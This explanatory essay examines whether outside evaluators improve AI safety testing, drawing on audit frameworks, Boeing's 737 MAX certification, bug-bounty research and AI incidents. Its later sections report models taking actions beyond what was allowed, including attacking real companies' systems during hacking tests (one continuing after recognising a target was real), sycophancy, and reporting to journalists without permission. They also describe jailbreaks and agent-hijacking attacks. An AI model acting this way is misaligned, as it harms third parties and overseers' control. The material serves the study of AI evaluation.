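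In the earlier example, a chatbot filter stops running after the thirtieth message. A level 1 auditor who tries only short conversations has to accept the company's word that the filter checks everything. A level 2 auditor asks for a sample of the logs and finds the fault if the sample includes some long conversations. A level 3 auditor monitors the live service continuously, so finding the fault doesn't depend on which conversations are sampled.

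A Level 3 audit would last for years. The auditors would have white-box access to all models and could examine any decision, including major ones while managers are making them. The audit would still depend on trust that the monitoring works and that at least one of the several auditors is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues admit that someone who expected the company to exploit every opportunity to cheat would not rely on such an audit when the stakes were very high.

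Level 4 assumes that the company is trying to cheat and has plenty of resources to do it. Separate teams would make surprise inspections, check the computing hardware for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. The remaining risks are a method of evasion that the designers of the checks hadn't foreseen, or an unknown weakness in a long-established form of encryption. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments might need this level of certainty to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

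In January 2026 they considered only level 1 achievable. They expected level 2 to become possible by the middle of the year with some investment, and levels 3 and 4 perhaps during 2027. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for levels 3 and 4. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as the next goal for the most advanced developers.

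METR's arrangement with Anthropic seems closest to level 2, because the ban on discussing the models' architecture rules out level 3. A company determined to hide something probably still can at level 2, because audits at the lower two levels may detect errors but are less likely to detect fraud, according to Brundage and colleagues.

A company's own report would come below level 1. The tests behind it may be better than any outsider's, but the reader has to trust the company about how it ran them, what it found and what it left out.

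### The risks of letting people in

In late 2025, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, held three workshops with evaluators, developers and security specialists. The aim was to find out which kinds of outside access threaten a developer's security, and how. Hurel and colleagues used the results to build a matrix of eight kinds of access and eight risks. Google supported the project.

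They rate a risk as high if an attack would be significantly harder without that kind of access, medium if the access helps but isn't the main route, and low if it contributes only indirectly. The table gives the high ratings.

| What the evaluator can use | Risks rated high |
|---|---|
| Requests and replies | Jailbreaks |
| The model's internals, read only | Theft of the model; accidental leaks |
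| The model's internals, with power to change them | Tampering; jailbreaks; use of the model to cause harm; access that continues after the work ends |
| Settings, such as the developer's standing instructions to the model | None |
| Training data | Reconstruction of the developer's methods; accidental leaks |
| Test data and results | Accidental leaks |
| Connected tools and software | Access that continues after the work ends |
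| Computing infrastructure | Stolen logins; access that continues after the work ends |

The ability to change the model is the most dangerous kind of access, because someone who has it could remove the safeguards or plant hidden behaviour that affects every later user. But fine-tuning, which changes the model, is also one of the better ways for evaluators to find out what it can do. Fine-tuning requires only grey-box access, so a scale from black-box to white-box access is a poor guide to risk.

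Even black-box access carries some risk, since an evaluator could collect enough replies to train an imitation of the model. Hurel and colleagues consider access to requests and test results the least risky overall, but their own ratings don't quite support this, because access to settings is the only kind without a high risk rating.

The ratings are based on research, public incidents and the experts' judgement, not on a count of evaluations that went wrong. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative, and many of their examples don't involve evaluators. One that comes close is LLaMA, which Meta gave to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network. But Meta had given the researchers copies, which is much riskier than letting people examine a model on the company's own machines.

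Employees can steal secrets too. In 2025 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with economic espionage, alleging that he took information about the hardware and software the company used to train AI. A useful comparison of outsiders with employees therefore assumes good controls on both. For outsiders, Hurel and colleagues recommend logins that expire automatically, records of each session and working environments that block file exports.

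Brundage and colleagues add that a secure environment should stop the developer from watching or influencing the tests, because a developer who knows the questions can train the next model to pass them. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have tried OpenMined's software, which protects both the developer's and the testers' secrets, but so far only on small systems that were not in production.

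### What happened at Boeing

Under a programme that began in 2005, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers do part of the work of certifying aircraft. Boeing paid its "authorized representatives", but in this role they were supposed to represent the FAA. Their inside knowledge and official duty ought to put them in a stronger position than an ordinary in-house tester.

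The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. MCAS, flight control software that could push the plane's nose down, played a central part in both crashes. Democratic staff on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote its report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), after an 18-month investigation.

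In June 2016, some Boeing engineers raised the possibility that a sensor could feed MCAS wrong data, and questioned whether pilots would have trouble if the software activated repeatedly. Both problems contributed to the first crash more than two years later. According to the committee, the engineers' colleagues largely dismissed these concerns or failed to deal with them adequately. This supports the developers' claim that insiders know where to look. It also means that finding a fault is of little use if the people told about it can proceed anyway.

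The committee found several cases in which authorized representatives raised important safety issues inside Boeing but did not pass them on to the FAA, and were not required to. It concluded that the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing and that the representatives could not act independently of the company.

In November 2016, at the height of the certification work, Boeing surveyed more than 520 people in the unit that did this work for the FAA. Of the representatives who responded, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of those said it had happened more than once. They mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion between their two roles. When Congress asked Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, about the survey, he emphasised that 97% of employees understood how to report such pressure.

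The survey recorded what people perceived, so it cannot show how many of them approved something they should have rejected. But the FAA had already found, in investigations that led to a 2015 settlement with Boeing, that employees who were supposed to represent the agency were representing Boeing instead. The settlement specified that the two most senior people in the programme would not advocate for the company.

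A separate review by the Transportation Department's inspector general found that limitations in the FAA's guidance and procedures had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). The FAA did not analyze the software in detail until January 2019, after the first crash. The agency's draft concluded that Boeing had complied with the regulations in its handling of MCAS.

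Outsiders can come under pressure too. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that senior FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts in favour of Boeing's business interests, for example over the protection of rudder cables on the 737 MAX. In a 2020 survey of the FAA's aircraft certification staff, 54% said the agency did not delegate work appropriately, and 56% thought outside influence on the agency was excessive and affected safety. The Boeing case is therefore a warning about any tester whose superiors want the product approved, including testers at public agencies.

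The pressure has been hard to remove. The FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible undue pressure in June 2019 and March 2020, according to Claims Journal (2020). In 2024 the inspector general judged the FAA's efforts to deal with allegations of pressure in Boeing's factories "not effective", according to AIN's *DOT IG* (2024). In a Boeing survey from May 2024, obtained by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024), only 47% of respondents answered favourably when asked whether their teams kept up their standards under schedule pressure. The 2024 findings concern production, not certification, so they cannot show whether the authorized representatives' position had improved.

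Regulators don't normally appoint AI developers' safety staff, so a manager who overrules one of them is overruling only an employee. Hurel and colleagues think commercial pressure and the pace of development can leave AI companies with blind spots despite good intentions. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but Boeing's experience makes it plausible.

### When companies act on bad news

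Companies sometimes disclose results that make them look bad. Anthropic reviewed its own test records and disclosed that its models had attacked outside organisations. But by then the break-in at Hugging Face had already drawn attention to the problem, and staying silent might have hurt the company more if someone else had found out.

It can also be difficult to tell from outside why a company stopped. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the 737 MAX, had urged Boeing in the summer of 2018 to halt production temporarily because exhausted employees were working under too much pressure. Boeing kept up the pace. It finally suspended production in January 2020, and someone who knew only that date might have taken the decision for a delayed response to his warning. Boeing's own explanation was that it had about 400 undelivered planes in storage and did not know when regulators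 would let them fly. (The House committee found no evidence that the production problems Pierson described had contributed to either crash.)

Even when a company holds back a product because its own tests went badly, the public learns about that decision but not the others. Suppose two AI developers each announce that they have cancelled a release for safety reasons. Their public records would be the same even if one safety team had asked for a cancellation once that year, while the other had asked ten times and managers had refused nine of those requests.

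Some good decisions are also invisible to the public. If staff find a fault during training and fix it within a week, no release is late and the company has nothing to announce. Public cases can therefore show that a company sometimes listens to its testers, but not how often. Collecting more cases would not help much while companies choose which ones to publicise.

Working out the rate would require a list of staff warnings and what managers did about each. A level 2 auditor would see part of this in release checklists and records of concerns that staff had raised with management. For Boeing, the House committee had to compile this information after 346 deaths, from about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. The committee got the survey on undue pressure through a whistleblower.

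## Whether additional outside testers find more failures

People who want companies to bring in outside testers often make two claims at once. The first is that a second team will find faults the first team missed, because different people try different things. The second is that a team that has tested many companies' systems will be better at finding faults than a team that has tested only one. A company that only wants a second team could hire testers who have never seen a competitor's model, but broad experience has to come from a multi-client firm or a government institute that tests several developers. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good, but there is much less evidence for the second.

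### What a second team adds

Suppose a model has a particular flaw, and each of several teams has some chance p of finding it. A team then misses the flaw with probability 1 − p. If the teams' results are independent, so that one team's failure tells you nothing about whether the others will fail, you can multiply these probabilities to get the chance that every team misses it. The chance that at least one team finds the flaw is therefore

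1 − Π(1 − p)

where Π means "multiply together the values for all the teams". If the in-house team has a 0.6 chance and an outside team has 0.3, both miss the flaw with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and at least one finds it with probability 0.72. So an outside team that is only half as good still adds 12 percentage points. A second outside team of the same quality would raise the chance to 0.80 and a third to 0.86, which means that each team adds less than the one before.

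In practice, two teams' findings are rarely statistically independent. If the outsiders find only flaws that staff also find, the combined chance of finding a flaw stays at 0.6, and the company has paid only for confirmation. If they find only flaws that staff miss, it rises to 0.9. An outside team's overall success rate is therefore a poor guide to its value. A team that finds half of all flaws adds five percentage points if staff already know about nine-tenths of its findings, while a team that finds a fifth of all flaws adds ten if half of its findings are new.

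Two teams can overlap heavily even if they never speak to each other, because some flaws are easier to find than others. For example, half of 200 flaws might be easy to find and half hard. Staff find 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, while outsiders find 50% and 10%. These rates average to the same 0.6 and 0.3 as before, and the teams still work independently on each flaw.

| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | All flaws |
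|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Found by staff | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Found by outsiders | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Found by both | 45 | 3 | 48 |
| Found by at least one team | 95 | 37 | 132 |

Together the teams find 66% of the flaws, not the 72% that the simple calculation predicts. The outsiders add 12 flaws to the staff's 120, half as many as predicted, because most of the flaws they find are easy ones that the staff have already found.

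### Estimating how many flaws remain

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and checking how many fish in a second catch have marks. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for flaws in AI systems. Suppose staff find 40 flaws and outsiders find 25, with 20 in common, so the two teams have found 45 different flaws. Staff found 20 of the outsiders' 25, or 80%. If those 25 are a fair sample of all the flaws, then staff found about 80% of the total. The total is therefore about 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50, which leaves about five flaws undiscovered.

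This estimate is too low if the teams share a blind spot. If both teams test only in English, and another 30 flaws appear only in other languages, the teams' counts and overlap stay the same, so the estimate is still 50. The true number is 80, and 35 flaws remain undiscovered instead of five. A large overlap can mean either that the teams have found nearly everything or that they looked in the same places.

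Differences in difficulty cause the same error, but a smaller one. The table has 200 flaws, but the estimate would be 120 × 60 ÷ 48 = 150, even though both teams looked for the hard ones.

The estimate can also be too high if a company sends outsiders to the parts of a system that its staff have not tested, because the two teams will then find few flaws in common. In the first example, an overlap of five flaws instead of 20 would raise the estimate to 200. A useful estimate requires two teams to search the same system separately and then agree on which of their reports describe the same flaw. Matching reports could be difficult for AI models, because two differently worded jailbreaks may exploit the same weakness.

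In ordinary software, people who search for flaws separately seldom find the same ones. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) covers more than 2,600 vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit). More than one party independently discovered 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser and 21.9% for Android. Earlier studies had put the rediscovery rate at 1% to 9%. These figures do not show how many flaws remain, because the finders may have searched different parts of the software. Repairs also lower the rate, since nobody can rediscover a flaw that the company has already removed.

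### What happens when more people search software

In a 2013 experiment, researchers hired 30 web developers to review the code of a small web application for security flaws. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three types, and every developer missed at least one. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that did not exist. Adding reviewers may therefore bring more false alarms to sort out as well as more discoveries.

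Bug bounty programmes, in which a company offers a reward to anyone who reports a new vulnerability, show what outsiders can add to professional security teams working on large products. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of rewards for Chrome and Mozilla's Firefox browser. Outsiders in these programmes contributed 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. Google paid 501 rewards totalling about $580,000, or roughly $1,160 each, and Mozilla paid 190 totalling about $570,000, or roughly $3,000 each.

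Google and Mozilla might eventually have found some of these flaws themselves, so the percentages don't measure how many the companies would have missed for good. Even when outsiders only find a flaw sooner, that matters if an attacker would otherwise have found it before the staff did.

Finifter and colleagues concluded that both programmes were cost-effective compared with hiring full-time researchers. SiliconANGLE's *Vulnerability Rewards Programs Pay Greater Economic Rewards than Hiring Full-Time Researchers* (2013) put the advantage at up to 100 times. But rewards are only part of the cost. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023) notes that programmes also waste effort on invalid and duplicate reports. Bounties look cheap partly because people who search and find nothing usually aren't paid.

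*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) provides some evidence that outside testers find more flaws than an in-house team would if the company gave it the same extra hours. The study covered 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a website where companies run bounties. Discoveries in a programme grew as the number of researchers to the power of 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many discoveries. Some of this may be because companies with many flaws and generous rewards attract more researchers.

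Individual researchers, however, tended to run out of discoveries. Within one programme, the frequency of a researcher's kth discovery fell as k^−1.85, while the total reward up to that point rose only as k^1.40, so the expected payoff, which is the product of the two, fell as k^−0.45. Across all programmes together, the expected payoff rose slowly, as k^0.19, so researchers did better by moving between programmes. Many seem to have moved. In the simplest of four regressions, each new programme was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports at each existing programme in the month it opened.

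Maillart and colleagues infer that each researcher finds the flaws that suit their skills and habits of thought, then has much more trouble finding others. If so, an hour from a new tester should find more than another hour from someone who has already searched for weeks. They had no data on how long people worked, though, so some researchers may have stopped because a newer programme offered easier money. Still, the code-review and bounty studies together give good reason to add different people.

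### What government testers found in AI systems

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) is the most detailed public account of failures that outside testers found in AI systems. In May 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute began attacking the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and operates a computer for its user. The work continued through both releases, in July and August. The institute tested a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute tested it again.

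The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. They included universal jailbreaks that worked against the monitoring systems, and faults in the product's configuration that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI responded by changing the product, correcting how it enforced its policies and retraining some of its classifiers, the models that sort permitted from forbidden content. According to the institute, by the end a universal attack required sophisticated techniques, and developing one would probably have triggered enough warnings for OpenAI to ban the account.

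OpenAI had turned off those bans for the testers and let them read the reasoning of its monitoring models. It acknowledged that some of the flaws would have been much harder to find without this help. The prototypes were also unfinished, so OpenAI's staff might have found some of the same problems before release. OpenAI mentions more than 5,000 hours of testing in three other campaigns but doesn't say how many of the institute's discoveries those campaigns also made, so outsiders can't calculate how much the institute added.

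The American institute, CAISI, provided a clearer case of a second team finding what others had missed. Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped its staff understand the design, but they found two new vulnerabilities while testing the released product. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent could use in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

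CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made these flaws useless to an attacker. Its staff then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The product was already in use, so OpenAI's own pre-release testing had missed the flaws. Finding them required people who understood both conventional hacking and AI agents, which suggests that a second team is more useful when it has skills that the first lacks.

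Other outsiders also found problems in ChatGPT Agent. The research organisation FAR.AI found three partial vulnerabilities in 40 hours, according to VentureBeat. It also warned that the product relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could leave it exposed if the monitoring failed. The security company Aurascape announced that its researchers had reported a possible way around the safeguards in the agent's cloud workspace. OpenAI patched it within two weeks, according to TechIntelPro's *Aurascape Aura Labs Resolves ChatGPT Agent Mode Vulnerability* (2025). This was Aurascape's own account, and the flaw affected only a single user's session.

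These discoveries are hard to compare with in-house results. In its system card for ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI reports how often the product avoided unsafe answers on fixed sets of conversations. On the older set, it did as well as o3, an earlier model. But a product can have a good average on such a test and still have a serious flaw. For a proper comparison, OpenAI would have to publish a list of the flaws its own red-teamers found, alongside the outsiders' list.

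Outside testers continued to find problems in 2026, including the AI Security Institute's universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. In August, OpenAI described another of the institute's tests, in which GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions outside the simulated network it was supposed to attack. The institute thought that not explicitly telling the agents how they could use the internet might have contributed.

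Anthropic has also worked with both institutes. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that it gave them access to its systems at several stages of development. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that the testers found previously unknown vulnerabilities and attack techniques at both companies. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, also credits the work with concrete security improvements, but refers readers to the companies' posts for details. Most public information about these collaborations therefore comes from the participants, who would like the work to look productive.

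Outside testers sometimes don't find the failures they look for. Anthropic invited people to attack a prototype of its "constitutional classifiers", which are filters against jailbreaks. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak, and despite much effort none succeeded. This suggested that the prototype was hard to jailbreak, but the prototype also refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. Anthropic therefore had to change it, and the changed version needed its own tests.

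### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) called it the first joint evaluation of its kind. Each company used the other's API, with some of the external safety filters relaxed. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. For comparison, Anthropic ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

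Much of the work used an AI agent built on Claude, which invented unusual situations and held long conversations with the model under test. Anthropic combined about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns with 250 of 80 turns to produce the misuse scores. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations, usually without being told which model had taken part, and people reviewed some of the material.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Anthropic expected to help with clearly harmful requests, including requests for bomb recipes and advice on planning terrorist attacks. The testers had given the models standing instructions that encouraged cooperation, but after that a simple request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things, though it resisted more and the testers often had to give it a more elaborate excuse. On most tests, o3 did about as well as Anthropic's best models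 or better, but it refused harmless requests somewhat more often.

Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user. In the worst cases, a model at first questioned a simulated user's apparent delusions but began encouraging them after a few turns. This was especially common in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, so Anthropic's tests also found a problem in its own model.

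The exercise probably uncovered faults that the developers had missed, but the published results don't show how many. OpenAI may already have known, for example, that GPT-4.1 was too permissive. Bowman and colleagues say that OpenAI's tests helped Anthropic learn about limitations in its own models. They also argue that one research team cannot explore all the possible scenarios. VentureBeat reported that both companies found reasoning models more resistant to jailbreaks than general chat models.

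Anthropic avoided precise comparisons between the two companies' models. Its testers knew Claude much better, had more access to it and had built their tools around it. They could not include o3-pro, which was incompatible with the API those tools best supported, or run tests that required the models' private reasoning. They also tested OpenAI's models outside ChatGPT, whose extra filters might have blocked some of the harmful replies.

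### Whether experience of other systems helps

Anthropic's testers did benefit in one respect from their experience with another system, Claude. They had already seen it occasionally report wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, and had described this in the Claude 4 system card. They then looked for the same behaviour in OpenAI's models and found it in all of them. In one simulation, GPT-4.1 was managing a city's water supply during a drought and emailed journalists about unfair distribution. A team that had never seen a model do this might not have thought to test for it.

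Code-review experiments make it plausible that additional outside testers find more failures. In one, a significant number of developers who had missed a common vulnerability found it once someone warned them it was there. A tester who has seen a flaw at another company can give that kind of warning. Such warnings help with flaws that recur but may do little for flaws nobody has seen before.

General experience seems less reliable. In the experiment with 30 web developers, more experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate or effective. But the researchers studied individual reviewers, so the result may not apply to specialist teams that have tested several AI developers' models.

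The bounty studies don't settle the question either. Researchers on HackerOne earned more by moving between programmes, but new programmes have many easy flaws that nobody has reported yet. After a launch, the rate of discoveries fell to about 40% of its earlier level with every tenfold increase in the programme's age. A researcher could therefore do better in a second programme without having learned anything from the first. Maillart and colleagues advise companies to focus on recruiting new researchers rather than keeping those who have already done well.

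A fair test of whether experience with competitors' models helps would give one model to two teams with equal skill, time and access, only one of which had that experience, and count the distinct flaws each found. None of these studies did that. The government institutes have tested several developers' models, but they also had specialist staff and unusual access, so it is unclear from their published successes how much their broad experience helped. Testers who work with several developers may also repeat the same mistake with each, as when Irregular's faulty test settings affected three developers.

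### Reports from uninvited researchers

Companies cannot always know who will find the next flaw. The typical person rewarded for finding a flaw in Chrome or Firefox received only one reward, according to Finifter and colleagues. A company that hired only testers who had already found many flaws in its product would have missed most of these people. This is a good reason to accept reports from anyone, in addition to hiring a few evaluators.

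Software companies have had ways for outsiders to report flaws for years, but Stanford HAI's account of an October 2024 workshop describes AI developers as well behind. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said that penetration testers had rules about whom to tell and when, whereas his procedure for AI flaws was to write a research paper and put it online. If a flaw affects a model that many other companies use through an API, it is unclear whether the researcher should tell the developer, those companies or both.

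Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a system of "coordinated flaw disclosure" for AI. Developers would publish fuller descriptions of their models, software would help verify reports, and an adjudication process would handle disputes. The range of reportable flaws would change as new uses of AI became common. The system would cover problems that security programmes often ignore, such as a chatbot discriminating against some users.

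Researchers also need legal protection. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said existing law covers security testing of software but should also explicitly cover research into bias, toxicity and other harmful output. Many speakers wanted a "safe harbour", a promise that researchers who follow certain rules will not face punishment for their work. Brundage and colleagues also support one, but only for testers who follow established good practice, to avoid leaving a gap in liability.

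An open channel will also attract bad reports, and AI developers may find them harder to sort than software companies do. Rumman Chowdhury pointed out that AI systems are probabilistic, which makes it hard to identify exactly what harm they do and how. A developer may therefore be unable to reproduce a real failure. Anthropic says there is no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, although some unlock only minor misbehaviour and others unlock a wide range of dangerous help. It has proposed its own scheme and asked for criticism.

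Casey Ellis, the founder of the bounty company Bugcrowd, was more optimistic and told the workshop that finding AI vulnerabilities was very similar to finding software vulnerabilities. He has a commercial interest in that view, but Lauren McIlvenny, who works on AI security incidents at Carnegie Mellon University, also stressed the similarities. She estimated that about half the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems would disappear if developers followed secure development practices. For those flaws, better engineering inside the company would help more than another team of testers.

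## What a multi-client firm carries from one client to the next

An evaluator that works for several developers takes its tests and experienced staff from one job to the next. It can also compare its clients and warn all of them when something goes wrong at one. Developers benefit from this, but it uses knowledge that each may want to keep from its competitors.

### How learning passes between clients

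Tests are the easiest thing to reuse with another client. A realistic simulated company for a model to attack has many parts, so an evaluator that has built one will want to use it again. Irregular says that several leading developers use its evaluation platform, and its *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* names OpenAI and Anthropic as users of its test suite. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Anthropic and the British government also used Irregular's SOLVE framework, which scores the difficulty of hacking tests.

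Reuse can improve a test. If one developer's model finds a shortcut to the answer that the test's designer overlooked, the evaluator can close it before testing the next developer's model. But a developer that has seen a test can train on it, so the evaluator has to hide some of the material even from paying clients. Contracts may also limit reuse. OpenAI's terms allow assessors to use their work for non-commercial research, and on a strict reading this would stop an evaluator from selling an improved version of the same test to Anthropic.

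Staff carry knowledge that is harder to cover in a contract. Suppose a tester discovers that one developer's filter stops working in long conversations. At the next developer, she will try long conversations early, without having to say where she got the idea. A confidentiality agreement can stop her from describing the first filter, but it can hardly stop her from using what she learned. Clients could insist on separate teams, which would reduce the risk of leaks but also lose most of the benefit of testers' experience with other clients.

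An evaluator can also run the same test on several developers' models and tell a client that its model behaves unusually. This is delicate because the developers are competitors. Leaving out the other developers' names doesn't protect them much, because there are so few frontier developers that the client could often guess who they are.

Warnings are the most valuable thing to pass on and probably the most awkward. A useful warning often reveals that another client has had a problem, and that client may want time to fix it first. If the evaluator caused the problem, it also has its own reputation to protect. Security rules can make warnings harder too. Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators hold as little client data as possible and lose their access after a set time. That is sensible protection against theft, but an evaluator that deletes its logs when a job ends can't search them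 when another client reports a fault six months later.

Some lessons can spread between AI developers even if they don't share an evaluator. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, by Gekker, Segal and two colleagues (2025), describes common mistakes and good practices in testing models for dangerous abilities. All four worked at Pattern Labs, as Irregular was then called, so anyone could read advice that the firm's clients were paying for. The Frontier Model Forum has set up a system through which its six members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, share information about threats from frontier AI.

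### Rivals with the same auditor

Accounting provides better data on whether companies mind sharing an auditor, because listed US companies disclose who audits them. Daniel Aobdia's *Proprietary Information Spillovers and Supplier Choice* (2015) found that rivals were less likely to share an auditor when they had more valuable private information to protect. This shows that companies act as if their secrets might leak, but it doesn't show that auditors leak them, since companies would act the same way if their fears were groundless.

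Research on takeovers hints that some information does move between an auditor's clients. In *Shared Auditors in Mergers and Acquisitions* (2016), Dhaliwal, Lamoreaux and colleagues studied deals where the buyer and target already shared an auditor. Buyers paid lower premiums in these deals, and the effect was stronger when the same local office audited both companies. One explanation is that the buyer learned something about the target through the auditor. A more innocent one is that buyers who know the auditor's methods find the target's accounts easier to interpret, and so are less likely to overpay.

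Auditors also carry their working habits from one client to the next. Francis, Pinnuck and Watanabe (2014), in *Auditor Style and Financial Statement Comparability*, found that two companies in the same industry reported more comparable earnings if the same large firm audited both. That helps investors when the habits are good. Francis and Michas (2013) looked at bad habits in *The Contagion Effect of Low-Quality Audits*. They found that when one client of an audit office later had to correct overstated earnings, the office's other clients also had lower-quality earnings, for up to five years. An investor who hears about one failed audit therefore has some reason to worry about the same office's other clients.

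Accounting firms are only loosely comparable to AI evaluators. A large accounting firm can assign competitors to different offices, whereas Irregular had only about 45 employees. AI developers also have secrets worth more to a rival than most of what goes into annual accounts. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all used Irregular, so fear of leaks evidently didn't stop them, though they may have had few alternatives with the same skills. An evaluator that only sends requests to a model also learns much less about its client than an auditor who reads the client's books.

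### The open connection at Irregular

Irregular's tests include capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. In the tests that went wrong in 2026, the environment had a working internet connection, although developers believed it was closed and told their models so. A model that failed to reach its fictional target could look for it among real companies. The models also ran without the filters that developers add to their public products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

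In the earliest known case, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into outside systems. More cases involving Claude followed from April, and Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew the connection was open, and the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions either.

Anthropic found the fault because OpenAI, a competitor, disclosed a different accident on 21 July, the break-in at Hugging Face. On 23 July Anthropic began to search its own records and stopped all its hacking tests. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found three incidents across six runs. It notified Irregular on 27 July and began contacting the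 three organisations.

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had been involved too, and mentioned related incidents at other developers. Anthropic published its findings the next day. OpenAI followed on 4 August, and Meta confirmed its own case that week. Google said nothing in public until 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported the story.

| Developer | Outside systems that its models entered | How it learned of the fault | When the public learned |
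|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Those of three organisations, and others in the January case | Its own search, 23–24 July | 30 July; the January case in September |
| OpenAI | One website | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | One company's | Irregular told it in late July | Early August |
| Google | Three companies' | Irregular told it in late July | 18 September |

The same organisation may appear in several rows, so adding up the second column could count it more than once. Irregular's August postmortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, says that different models attacked the same real web domain because a fictional company in one scenario shared the domain's name.

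The table also corrects part of the press coverage. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Irregular's statement that it told all the affected developers in late July, but Anthropic says it had to tell Irregular first.

In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised in every run that the company was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, and then got into a security company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Google said Gemini also stopped by itself in all three of its cases.

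Anthropic's first search missed the January case. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic noticed a set of runs with internet access that it had not checked. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests and training unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to examine more closely. Anthropic says this search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, almost no other developer could search on that scale. An ordinary evaluator would find it harder still, and would depend on clients for any logs it did not keep.

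### Why nobody noticed for six months

Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about 1 in 23,500, although the two companies counted different sets of runs.

Rare events are easier to find in a large collection of logs. Suppose each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an incident and each of four clients has 5,000 runs. The chance that one client's runs contain at least one incident is

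1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 39%

The chance of at least one example across all 20,000 runs is about 86%. A firm that tests for all the clients is therefore more likely than any single client to have an example in its records.

Someone still has to find the example. Irregular describes this as an unusually hard monitoring problem, because the models are supposed to attack things and ordinary security software flags nearly everything they do. The attacks on real companies were rare, but the open connection was there however the model behaved, and someone could presumably have found it by checking whether the test machines could reach the internet. Anthropic, which includes itself in the criticism, says it would have helped to check all the routes to the internet carefully before testing and to watch the logs during the tests.

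The pace of the work probably made matters worse. Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations before a release, usually with a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. Anthropic reports that each run in its incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. A long run could take up about half of even a 72-hour turnaround, leaving little time for anyone to read what the model had done.

Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, mentioned time pressure himself at a conference in London on 3 November. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that he attributed the attacks to human error and said the fix was straightforward and took less than a day. If so, the hard part was finding the fault.

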